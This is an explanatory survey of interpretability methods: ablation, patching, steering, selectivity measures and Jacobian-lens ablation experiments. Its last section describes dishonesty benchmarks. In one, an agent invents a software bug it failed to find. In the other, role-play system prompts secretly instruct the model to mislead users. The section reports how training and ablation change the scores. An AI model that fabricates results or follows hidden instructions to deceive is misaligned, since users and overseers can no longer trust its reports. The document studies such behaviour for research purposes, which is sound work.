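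Erasing a direction also differs from weakening it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studied a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting any. Across three models and seven concepts, newly trained probes had an average AUC of 0.928 both with and without the filter. A new probe can use larger weights to make up for the shrinkage, but the model's later layers have fixed weights, so the filter might still change the model's behaviour. The erasure methods LEACE and iterative projection did make the concepts harder to predict from the activations, but this experiment didn't test what the models would then write. A new probe's performance after an edit is therefore not a reliable measure of how the edit affects the model.

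### Why removing a used direction may change nothing

Suppose a model's decision is the sign of

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + 0.5

and that each of the three values is −1 in the recipient run and 2 in the donor run.

| Edit to the recipient run | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.5 | negative |
| set one value to 0 | −1.5 | negative |
| set two values to 0 | −0.5 | negative |
| set all three values to 0 | 0.5 | positive |
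| patch one value to 2 | 0.5 | positive |

Patching any one of the three values can flip the decision, but ablating any one of them does not, because either of the other two is enough to keep the sum negative. Each value is therefore sufficient to change the decision but not necessary to maintain it. Ablating only one value at a time would make it look as if none of them matters.

Khemais makes the disagreement exact for models in which contributions add up in this way. If one unit of a component's value changes the sum by β, then

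- patching changes the sum by β × (donor value − recipient value)
- zeroing changes the sum by −β × (recipient value)

In the example, these are 3 and 1. Khemais proves that neither quantity limits the other, and constructs cases with any number of components from two upwards where patching any one component flips the decision but ablating a single component never does. The reverse can also happen, because patching a component that has the same value in both runs does nothing, but zeroing it may change the decision.

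The mean of −1 and 2 is 0.5, so ablating one value to its mean would change the sum by 1.5, which is still too little to flip the decision. Setting the value to zero, the mean or the donor value is thus a small, medium or large dose of the same edit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts zero and the dataset mean on one scale in this way. An ablation may have no visible effect simply because the dose was too small.

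The theorem assumes that removing one contribution leaves the others unchanged. In a transformer, removing an attention head's output changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, and so the MLP's output. Khemais measured this interaction in small transformers under 39 different ablations. The larger the interaction, the worse the additive model predicted the result (rank correlation −0.83).

A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), looked for the disagreement in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using prompts like the one about John and Mary. It appeared in most of the five cases tested but was weak or absent in at least one. The disagreement therefore occurs in a real model, but five cases are little evidence of how common it is.

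### Repair by later layers

In a real model, unlike in the example with three values, the remaining values may change in response to an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another can compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and could have taught it to compensate. The measured effect of an ablation is then only what remains after this compensation, and it can be much smaller than the component's normal contribution.

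*Every Ablation Is a Dose* summarises work by Rushing and Nanda, who attribute part of this repair to normalisation. Removing *spider* from the example activation shortens it from 5.52 to 5.02, so after the next layer's normalisation everything that remains is 10% larger than it would have been without the ablation. If another part of the activation supports the same answer, this increase makes up some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute another part of the repair to a small number of neurons that counteract the erasure.

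Some apparent repair after an ablation happens without any backup component. *The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token. Suppose a component adds 4 to the right answer's logit and a later layer subtracts 1 in response. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 3, as if something had replaced a quarter of the component's contribution.

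*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives a way to look for real backups. The researcher measures the effect of removing a candidate component from the intact model, then measures it again after removing the main components for the task. Removing a dormant backup has little effect the first time and a much larger effect the second.

In the example with three values, setting any one of them to zero raises the sum by 1 whether or not the others are present, so a score based on the sum would be zero for all three. The method can therefore find components that become important after an ablation but may miss ones that were redundant all along. To find redundant components, the researcher has to remove several together.

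### How many directions to remove

Wang and Reid compared two widths of ablation in the residual stream. The narrow version removes the lens vector for the concept that a prompt asks about. The wide version removes the span of the ten lens vectors that best reconstruct the activation at each layer and position. They chose these ten from an unedited run, so the edit could not affect the choice. The table shows how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

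| Model and layers edited | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers | 72% | 64% |
| Ouro-2.6B, second of four loops only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Huginn-0125, last part of the repeated block | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

As a control, they removed the vectors of unrelated words. With one such vector, every answer survived on all three models, and with ten, 97% survived on Qwen. So the damage depends on which directions they removed.

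The wider edit made only a modest difference for Qwen. Most answers stayed the same even with ten directions removed throughout the middle layers, which suggests that much of the information the model needed lay outside those directions or was available at other layers.

Removing one direction from Ouro's second loop changed none of the 42 answers. On its own, this result could have misled a researcher into concluding that the loop's lens directions play no part in the task. Wang and Reid attribute the difference between removing one direction and removing ten to repair by the later loops, which can restore one missing direction but not ten. Removing the concept's single direction from all the loops they normally edit left only 71% of Ouro's answers intact, which fits this explanation because the later loops could no longer restore it.

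However, the narrow edit targets one named concept, while the wide edit targets whatever is prominent in the activation, so the two differ in more than the number of directions. If the wide edit also removes the answer's direction, that could explain some of the extra damage. Removing the answer's lens vector left 19% of Ouro's answers correct, 53% of Qwen's and none of Huginn's. A fairer test of width would start with the concept's direction and add others one at a time, leaving out those for the answer.

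The choice of layers also matters. On Huginn, editing the last part of the repeated block had almost the same effect as editing all three parts that Wang and Reid tested. Applying the wide edit only to the second-to-last part left 27 of 28 answers intact. A lens vector there is too far from the layer it was computed for, so the edit may have missed the direction the model was using.

### The J-space ablation procedure

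*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a wide ablation to test what a model can do with little of its J-space content. It works as follows:

1. Run the model without edits and note its ten most likely output tokens.
2. Run it again. At each position, and at each layer in a chosen band, find the ten most strongly active lens vectors.
3. Set the activation's projection onto each of these vectors to zero, except for vectors whose tokens are on the list from step 1.
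4. Continue the run with the edited activations.

The directions vary by position and layer, so the researcher doesn't need to know which concepts the model is using. The procedure is therefore suitable for testing whole benchmarks, where nobody has labelled the intermediate steps.

The exemption in step 3 helps distinguish effects on the model's reasoning from direct effects on its output. When the model answers "8" to the question about the animal that spins webs, removing the vector for "8" would directly lower the score of the right answer, even if the reasoning were intact. With the exemption, the ablation can remove *spider* and *legs* but leaves "8" alone. If the answer then changes, it is more likely that the ablation disrupted the reasoning.

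This separation is imperfect because lens vectors overlap. In the three-dimensional example, exempting *ant* would not protect its reading, because removing *spider* alone lowers it from 1.70 to 0.32. An answer can therefore still lose support if its vector resembles those of the removed concepts. The exemption also protects *spider*, the step the procedure should remove, if the model predicts it as a plausible next word.

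Ablating the ten strongest vectors removes fewer than half of the roughly 25 that are typically active in the middle layers, and several of those ten may be forms of the same word. Weaker content stays in place, so a task the model can still do after the ablation may still depend on J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues used three strengths of ablation, light, medium and heavy, which differed in the band of layers they edited. To check that ablation removes something the model needs, they applied it to two-hop prompts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers almost perfectly. Heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to nearly zero but changed its predictions on ordinary text much less. When they asked the model to describe its own experience, they edited only the layers from 38% to 54% of its depth, because removing more vectors or editing later layers tended to make the answers incoherent.

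## How selectivity and collateral damage are measured

An edit is selective if it changes the behaviour it targets much more than it changes anything else. Measuring selectivity takes two numbers, a target effect and an off-target effect. Both depend on the strength of the edit, so comparing two edits at a single strength can give the wrong answer about which is more selective.

### Comparing edits at equal target effect

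Suppose edits A and B are both meant to make a model answer questions about spiders as if they were about ants. The numbers in this table are invented. The target effect is the share of answers that change as intended, and damage is the drop in accuracy on unrelated questions, in percentage points.

| Strength | A: target effect | A: damage | B: target effect | B: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% | 3 |
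| 2 | 40% | 6 | 60% | 8 |
| 3 | 60% | 15 | 80% | 20 |

At equal target effect, edit B is clearly better than edit A. Changing 40% of the answers does 6 points of damage with A and 3 with B, and changing 60% does 15 points with A and 8 with B. A looks more selective when the two are compared at equal strength, because it does less damage at every strength, but it also changes fewer answers.

Dividing the target effect by the damage still favours the worse edit, A, which has a ratio of 10 at strength 1, compared with 7.5 for B at strength 2. Each edit's ratio falls as its strength increases, because damage grows faster than the target effect.

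The remedy is to test each edit at many strengths and compare the resulting curves. If two curves cross, the better edit depends on how large an effect the researcher needs. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning this way and found that target effects and side effects generally rise together. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead holds the damage constant. It searches for the strength at which each method's text has a coherence score of 80, then compares how strongly the text shows the intended trait.

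*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the target effect at seven steering strengths and summarises it as the slope of a straight line fitted to the results. It also reports the share of inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect, which an average can hide. A slope is a poor summary if the effect rises and then falls as strength increases, as it did in Wu and colleagues' audit of concept steering.

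### A trend that came from the measurements

That audit also shows how a careless comparison can produce a false finding. With a common recipe, steering seemed to work better as Qwen3 models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues attribute the trend to three choices:

- **Units.** The recipe multiplied each difference of means by the same number in every model. The length of this difference varied between 12% and 27% of the activation's length, so the same nominal strength meant a different edit in each model.
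- **Measure.** The recipe recorded only the probability of the target's first token. The audit instead used the log-probability of the target minus that of a control, such as *Paris* minus *Tokyo*.
- **Layer and strength.** With one fixed layer and strength, the share of concepts that passed the audit's controls varied between 25% and 88% from model to model. When the researchers chose both settings using other concepts, the share was between 71% and 100%.

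They conclude that correcting any one of these choices removes the trend. The evidence is clearest for the measure, because the experiment that varied the other two choices always used the log-probability difference and found no significant trend in any combination. With the old units and fixed settings, the 95% confidence interval for the slope only just included zero (−0.02 to 0.62). The audit shows that the recipe can't establish a trend, but even the main corrected analysis is compatible with a moderate increase, so larger models may still be somewhat easier to steer.

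### What each off-target measure misses

Measuring perplexity on unrelated text takes little compute and needs no labels, but perplexity averages over every token. If an edit makes the correct token 1,000 times less likely at one position in every thousand and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by only 0.7%, even if that token was the answer to a question. Improvements on some tokens can also offset damage on others.

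KL divergence on ordinary text is never negative at any position, so changes at different positions can't cancel out in the average. Averaging still dilutes rare failures, though, and KL divergence increases whether a prediction gets better or worse.

A simpler measure is how often the edited and unedited models agree on the most likely next token. It ignores any change that leaves the top token the same, and it treats a switch between two synonyms like a switch from a true answer to a false one. It can also miss the loss of a specific ability. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes disabling the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that best copied lens directions between positions. The top token changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% after disabling equally many random heads. But the model's rate of naming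 an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not lower it.

On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers many subjects, the model only has to select an option. It may still score well if it recognises answers it can no longer produce, or recalls facts it can't combine. Even heavy J-space ablation barely changes MMLU scores but nearly eliminates two-hop reasoning.

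An ablation can have side effects that neither perplexity nor MMLU detects. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport, influences its next answer about the same thing. Ablating one direction removed most of this influence. In 18 of 19 instruction-tuned models the ablation raised perplexity by at most 1.3%, and MMLU scores changed by no more than 3.5 points. Yet in two Qwen3 models, a test of closely related behaviour showed that the ablation also shifted answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to influence them.

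Open-ended generation can expose repetition and incoherence that next-token tests miss. Those tests give the model an intact text before every prediction, whereas in generation each error becomes part of the input for the next token. The usual approach is to have another language model grade the answers. Yang and colleagues grade concept expression, relevance and fluency from 0 to 2 and, following an earlier benchmark, also combine them in a harmonic mean:

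overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The combined score is zero if any grade is zero. An answer scores 1.5 if it fully expresses the concept but has a fluency grade of 1, or if it is fluent and relevant but only partly expresses the concept. Readers therefore can't tell a damaging edit from a weak one by the combined score alone. A fluent answer can also be false or unsafe, so the evaluation includes tests of mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and refusals. The most resource-intensive tests cover only 50 of the 500 concepts, so they provide limited evidence about unusual concepts.

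### Scoring what should change and what should stay

General tests rarely ask about an edited concept's closest relatives, where spillover is most likely. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for this purpose. In one of its examples, the researcher patches a feature for *continent* from a prompt about Tokyo into the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should become "Asia". When the researcher applies the same patch to "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, and uses these scores:

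- Cause is the share of questions about the edited attribute that get the donor's answer.
- Iso is the share of questions about other attributes that keep their original answer.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

On Llama2-7B, with entities held out from training, replacing the whole activation scored 40.5% on Disentangle. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%. Distributed alignment search scored 56.5%, and 60.1% when trained on both Cause and Iso.

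An edit that does nothing would have a Disentangle score of about 50%, slightly better than the autoencoder's. Its Iso would be 100% and its Cause near zero, because the benchmark generally keeps only questions that the model already answers correctly. Cause and Iso therefore need to be reported separately. They also trade off against each other. Patching more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, much as stronger steering increases both its effect and its damage.

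None of the five supervised methods separated country from language or latitude from longitude, although language and continent could be separated. This may reflect how the model stores the facts rather than a weakness of the methods. Iso also penalises reasonable inferences. If an edit makes a model place Paris in Japan, a consistent model should also place it in Asia, but the benchmark counts this as a failure. Whether it is collateral damage depends on whether the researcher wants to change only one stored attribute or also everything that follows from it.

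Later benchmarks have kept the basic design. *MIB* (2025) tests three attributes of cities and balances the prompts so that half ask about the edited attribute. Replacing the full vector fails completely on this test. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) used the same protocol to test a new method, which lost to distributed alignment search in all six comparisons. *SAEBench* (2025) applies Cause and Iso to sparse autoencoders, and *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applies them to class labels. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), the training data for editing a city's language contained five examples about language for every one about the attributes to protect. This ratio affects how a method balances changing the target attribute against preserving the others.

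*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) scores steering towards a value by subtracting spillover from the target effect instead of averaging. The target effect is how often a judge finds that the steered answer emphasises the target value more than the unsteered answer does, and spillover is the same rate for the other values. An edit that strengthens every value equally scores zero, but an edit can raise its score by suppressing the other values. With invented numbers, an edit with a target effect of 60% and spillover of 30% scores 30 points, while one with 75% and 50% scores 25, even though the second leaves the other values unchanged on average.

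### Random directions and competing concepts

A large enough edit may disrupt a model whatever the edit's direction, so the usual control is a random direction of the same length or, for ablation, the removal of a random direction. In Armstrong's experiments, the effect depended on which direction was removed. Removing a random direction left 75–106% of the first answer's influence in place, compared with at most 15% for the direction under study.

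A random direction can't show that an effect belongs to the named concept, however, because the direction may also carry something that related concepts share. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, use a competing concept as the control. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by rules, and one for utilitarian ethics, which judges them by welfare. A grader scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework, which gives

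selectivity = change in the target's score − change in the competitor's score

Asking for a framework in the prompt produced a selectivity between 0.75 and 1. With the vectors, average selectivity was below the threshold of 1/12 in all three models. Only 5–8% of each vector's squared length distinguished the two frameworks, so the cosine between the two vectors was about 0.84 to 0.90. Most of the rest seemed to represent a general request to apply an ethical framework.

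The shared component explains the vectors' similar effects better than weakness alone. In the main experiment, the vectors were at most half the length of the natural change and had too little effect to meet the researchers' own standard for usefulness. Two edits that weak would look interchangeable even if they pointed in quite different directions. But at twice the natural length, the vectors still moved both scores the same way, and vectors built by the same method for optimistic and pessimistic tones could be told apart.

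### Controls for removing many directions

Ablating the ten strongest lens vectors needs a different control, because removing ten random directions is a much smaller edit. In a model with 5,120-entry activations, such as Qwen3.6-27B, ten random perpendicular directions contain on average 0.2% of an activation's squared length, so removing them changes the activation by only about 4% of its length. The lens vectors, by contrast, are selected because the activation has large components along them.

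In the experiments on the model's descriptions of experience, Gurnee and colleagues matched the controls more closely. They took control directions from dictionaries of sparse-autoencoder features or of the model's own activations on unrelated text. At each position, they picked the one or ten entries best aligned with the current activation and reduced its components along them. They scaled this change to the size of the change J-space ablation would make at the same layer and position. The ten-direction version therefore matches J-space ablation in how the directions were selected, how many there were and how far the activation moved. For two-hop questions and ordinary text, they show a comparison with random directions instead.

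### Why equal length is a weak match for lens vectors

Two edits of equal length can disturb the next layer by very different amounts. Gurnee and colleagues fed vectors of length 1 into the following MLP block and divided the length of its output by the median output length for random directions. This gain was about 1 for lens vectors before the workspace layers, rose to roughly 10 within them, and fell again near the output. It stayed near 1 throughout for the output directions of individual MLP neurons.

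Random directions of equal length appear to be a weak control, though this is an inference from this measurement and not a finding of the paper. If a lens edit impairs a task and an equally long random edit doesn't, that may be because the MLP responds more strongly to lens vectors in general. Removing other strongly amplified directions might do as much damage, whatever concepts they represent.

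The factor of ten is only a rough guide to this problem. The test applied the MLP to each vector on its own, but in a real run the vector is part of a much larger activation, and the gain may depend on the rest of it. The test also covered only one MLP block, not the attention and later layers that the edit passes through.

A better control than a random vector is the lens vector of an unrelated concept, which the MLP should amplify by a similar amount. Another option is to match the interventions by how much they change the next block's output. Making the random vector ten times as long would be a poor correction because it could push the activation far outside its normal range. Sparse-autoencoder features are useful controls only if the MLP amplifies them too. Features with the most sharply peaked lens readouts had high gains, while the less peaked half had gains near 1, so using only that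 half as controls has the same weakness as using random directions.

One experiment in the paper compares lens vectors with each other. Sonnet 4.5 read a sentence that implied a concept, such as a country, and had to name a different one from the same category. Ablating the implied concept's lens vector in the early workspace layers made the model fail about five times as often. An edit of equal size along another concept's lens vector raised the failure rate only slightly. General amplification is unlikely to explain that difference.

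A control should have the same amplification as the edited direction when the claim is that an edit to *spider* affects only reasoning about spiders. Matching is less appropriate when the claim is that the model relies on lens directions as a group, because amplification may be what gives those directions their influence, and matching would then remove part of the effect under study.

### Activations outside the normal range

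An edit can also produce activations that never occur in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen even when every value comes from a real activation. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. The same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

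They also found such shifts in language models after editing activations with three common methods: mean-difference patching, sparse-autoencoder reconstruction and distributed alignment search. The edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural samples differed from each other.

The shift is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. But it can also activate parts of the network that are normally silent, as in the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described. Grant and colleagues show that this doesn't require a learned direction. In their small network, the natural activations are

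- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference of class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose last entry is negative, unlike in any natural activation. This changes the network's output to A, as intended, through a hidden unit that adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two and outputs the result if it is positive. That unit is zero for all four natural activations. For the second class B activation, the same vector changes the output through a unit that is also active for class A. One steering vector can therefore work through a normal pathway on one input and an abnormal one on another.

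Damage may also appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context value and a third class, C, to the network. After the edit, the network answered A when the value was below 0.75 and C when it was above. Without the edit, no value below 1 would produce C. Testing only values below 0.75 would make the edit look perfectly successful and free of damage.

They recommend that researchers report how far an edit moves activations from their natural distribution and test the edit in varied contexts. They also added a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. On synthetic data, this cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, and edits with smaller distances transferred better to a new task. A small distance makes an abnormal pathway less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a large one may be harmless if the shift is in directions that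 later layers ignore.

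## What removing or swapping Jacobian-lens directions impairs and what it spares

Editing Jacobian-lens directions affects some of a model's abilities far more than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains this by proposing that lens directions carry the concepts a model reports or uses in flexible reasoning, while automatic processing, such as continuing a text in the same language, relies on other representations. The evidence comes from swapping a single concept, ablating many lens vectors at once, and ablating the vectors for one topic.

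### Swapping the language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues ran the language swaps described earlier on eight passages. The table shows the results of swapping *Spanish* and *French* on a Spanish passage.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
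| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence interrupts the Spanish) | yes | yes |

Across the eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language changed to match the swapped-in language in nearly every trial, while its continuations of the text and its detection of a foreign sentence hardly changed. General damage can't explain the new answers, because it wouldn't specifically lead the model to name a French author or the French currency.

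The two unchanged tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers applied the swap to the question's tokens, so the activations at the passage's tokens still represented Spanish. The model could attend to those activations when continuing the passage and get the language from them. Swapping at every token of the passage and the continuation would be a stricter test.

The detection task has another problem. A lens-coordinate swap turns *Spanish* into *French* and *French* into *Spanish*, so the inserted sentence would still differ from its surroundings even if the researchers had applied the swap to the whole passage. The model could therefore answer "yes" after the swap whether or not it uses lens coordinates to find the odd sentence. Both objections are inferences from the design, and neither affects the questions whose answers changed.

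### Swapping a character count

In a similar experiment, the model read eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. It had to continue the text, say how many characters a line had, or give the first letter of that number. For one passage, it gave the number as "46" and the first letter as "F". The researchers then mapped every number in the forties onto the corresponding number in the sixties, at all token positions. The answers became "65" and "S", but the model still broke its lines at the same column. The pattern was the same for the other passages.

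The first-letter question is a particularly good test because the model never writes the number. The swap can't succeed just by making "65" a more likely output, so some later step must have used the new count.

The unchanged line breaks are less informative. Swapping two concepts does almost nothing when neither is present, and number tokens were absent from the readouts while the model continued the text. The result may therefore add nothing to what the readouts already showed, that the model tracks the line width in a form the lens doesn't detect.

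Another experiment shows that two such representations can vary separately. The researchers built a linear probe for Python code and removed its J-space component. They then showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was Python. This raised *python* in the lens readout but hardly moved the probe, whereas real Python code did move it. They repeated the test with verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, using 24 examples of each property. The instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens readout by several standard deviations and left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline, while real examples moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, past-tense sentences strongly activated the tense probe, but *past* stayed far down the lens ranking.

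The evidence does not include the opposite edit. If continuation relies on a representation outside J-space, changing only that representation should make the model continue a Spanish passage in French, or break its lines at a different column, while its answers to direct questions stay the same. Without this test, the results could also mean that continuation is harder to disrupt than a one-word answer.

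### Naming a concept and avoiding it

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, proposed testing the model with a method from research on human consciousness. People can sometimes produce a word they have seen without awareness, but deliberately avoiding that word seems to require awareness of it. The proposal appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of three responses Anthropic invited.

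Gurnee and colleagues adapted this into the avoidance experiment described earlier and also tested the opposite instruction. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies *France*, and the model had to name either the implied country or a different one. The table summarises the results for 63 such sentences.

| Where the researchers removed the concept's lens vector | Naming the concept | Avoiding the concept |
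|---|---|---|
| Early workspace layers (38–54% of depth) | almost unchanged | about five times as many failures |
| Late workspace layers (75–92% of depth) | less likely | even fewer failures |

The two edits have opposite effects on avoidance, so general damage doesn't explain both. The late layers seem to represent an intention to say the word, and removing the word's vector there suppresses the word under either instruction. The early layers seem to supply the concept for a different purpose, such as ruling out an answer.

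Whether a task needs a lens direction depends on the layer as well as the task, which complicates the division between flexible and automatic tasks. The model needed lens directions to name the language of a passage, a task counted as flexible, but it could still name an implied country after that country's lens vector was removed from the early workspace layers. Later layers may recover *France* from the rest of the sentence in time for the model to name it, but too late to exclude it.

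### Fourteen tasks under ablation

Swaps require the researcher to know which concept a model is using. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks at all three strengths of the J-space ablation described earlier, which exempts likely next tokens. They compared the results with those of an unedited smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the unedited score, even with the heaviest ablation | MMLU (multiple choice); finding the odd one out; SQuAD (locating an answer in a passage); classifying sentiment; CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable English) |
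| Well below unedited Haiku 4.5 | two-hop questions; TriviaQA (trivia questions without options); completing analogies; decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet; translation; summarisation; writing sonnets |
| Depends on how the model answers | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), in two versions: much more robust when the model writes out its reasoning than when it answers directly |

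The ablation changed predictions on ordinary text much less than it changed answers to two-hop questions. When a prediction on ordinary text did change, the original had often depended on something the model inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a quoted speech. The ablated model stayed fluent, but its continuations were more generic.

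The contrast between two-hop questions and ordinary text partly reflects how the researchers measured each. They scored the questions by whether the answer was right, and ordinary text by how often the most likely next token stayed the same. The second measure can hide serious damage at the few positions that require an inference.

For these two measures, the researchers also removed random directions in the medium range of layers, which is a weak control, for the reasons given in the previous section. On the fourteen tasks, the comparison with Haiku 4.5 shows how large the losses are, but not whether removing other influential directions would cause the same pattern. The researchers built six of the tasks, including four of the seven that had the largest losses, so the difficulty of these six is hard to compare with that of the standard benchmarks.

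### Flexible reasoning or the form of the answer

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the ablated model can still parse, classify and extract text, but struggles to form an abstract picture of the context and generate content from it. The TriviaQA result doesn't fit this conclusion neatly, because many trivia questions seem to need only a single fact, and elsewhere the paper lists one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks. The ablation hardly affected performance on MMLU, which also tests factual recall.

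The form of the answer separates the two groups of tasks at least as well. In all five spared tasks, the model chooses from a few options or labels, or copies words from a passage. In the seven impaired tasks, it has to produce an answer that the prompt doesn't supply, although a summary can reuse some of the original wording. This grouping is an inference from the list of tasks, but there are two reasons to think it matters.

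One difference between multiple-choice and open questions is the number of competing answers, which can make the same loss of information affect one score and not the other. Suppose the ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 3 and leaves all others unchanged. If the right option on a multiple-choice question was 5 above the next-best option, the model still chooses it. On an open question, any word in the vocabulary can compete, and if the closest one was only 2 below the right answer, the model now gets the question wrong.

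The ablation also exempts the vectors of the ten most likely next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, these probably include the letters of all the options. An open answer may take several tokens. When the model is about to write the first part of a name, the exemption protects that part but not necessarily the parts that follow.

The form of the answer can't explain all of the impairment, however. Answers to two-hop questions are short, often a single token, but the ablation almost eliminated correct ones. GSM8K provides a better comparison because the model answers the same problems with written reasoning and without it. Written reasoning requires far more text, so if producing text were the main difficulty, the ablation should have impaired it more than direct answers, but it impaired it less. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model writes down intermediate results that it would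 otherwise have to keep in J-space.

This result also depends partly on the exemption. When the model is about to write an intermediate value such as 21, that number is probably among its top ten predictions, so the procedure leaves its vector in place. The procedure can remove that vector if the model answers directly, because 21 is then not a likely next token. The comparison is therefore good evidence that unwritten intermediate values matter, but it doesn't show that written reasoning would survive an ablation without the exemption.

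The need for unstated steps and the form of the answer probably both contribute. An experiment that varies them independently could separate their effects. The table shows what results to expect if only one of them contributes.

| Question | Only unstated steps matter | Only the form of the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| One step, options listed | little effect | little effect |
| One step, open answer | little effect | large drop |
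| Two steps, options listed | large drop | little effect |
| Two steps, open answer | large drop | large drop |

TriviaQA roughly corresponds to the second row, though some of its questions need more than one step. Researchers could fill the third row by adding answer options to the existing two-hop questions. The wrong options would have to be plausible answers for related concepts, so that the model couldn't pick the right one by association alone. For a fair comparison, both formats would also need similar accuracy before the edit and the same exempt answer tokens.

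Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from J-space could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing in a language model. Under that definition, ablation spares automatic tasks by definition, so the results on the fourteen tasks can't test the claim that it does. The claim can be tested only if researchers can classify tasks before they see the results. They acknowledge that they have no general way to do this, and that they chose the tasks in the targeted experiments because it was clear which ones were automatic.

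### Language about experience

J-space ablation also changes how models write about experience. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness. After the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors from the early workspace layers, the models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but their writing was more detached and mechanical. A score for experiential language, which averages three yes-or-no judgements by a grading model, fell sharply. Control edits of the same size left the score near its original level.

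The effect extended beyond the model's descriptions of itself. When the researchers asked the model to describe the experience of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years, the answers produced under the edit were still detailed but read more like logs of events. Answers to direct questions about the model's own experience changed in the same way, though less strongly. In a test of story writing, the stories contained less experiential language, but a grader rated their quality only slightly lower.

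So the ablation affects one aspect of writing much more than overall quality. The simplest interpretation is that it makes words for thoughts and feelings less available, whoever the text is about. While the unedited model narrated, *thinking* was among the top ten lens tokens at 58% of position-layer combinations, and *feeling* at 17%. The ablation removes the most active vectors, so it must often remove those for words like these. The result doesn't show that the models' reports normally describe real experiences.

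The selectivity also depends on the model. On the smaller Haiku 4.5, the ablation made the answers less coherent before it changed their style.

Disabling attention heads is a partly independent check because it doesn't delete any direction from the residual stream. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the heads that best copied lens directions between positions (described in the previous section), 67% of the top 25 lens tokens stayed in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% after disabling random heads. Experiential language fell by about a third as much as it did under J-space ablation, and disabling random heads hardly changed it. Copying lens content between positions therefore seems to account for part of the effect.

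### Removing concepts that training added

Ablation can also test whether a change in behaviour after training depends on particular lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 using what they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted ten thousand tasks partway through, asked the model to reflect, and trained it to respond with ethical considerations relevant to the task. The training applied only to these reflections. The later tests included no prompts to reflect, and the model wrote no reflections.

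The effect was measured on two benchmarks. The first has 27 cases in which an agent has failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model has to summarise the agent's progress. The second has 100 role-play scenarios whose system prompts contain a hidden instruction to mislead the user. The model answered each case five times, and a grader scored the answers from 0, for openly disclosing the deception, to 1, for actively deceiving the reader.

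After training, words related to ethics and reflection were more active in the lens readouts. The researchers ablated the vectors for 176 such words on the first benchmark and 63 on the second, in both the trained and the untrained model. The table shows the dishonesty scores.

| Model | Invented bugs | Invented bugs, after ablation | Role-play | Role-play, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
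| Trained | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

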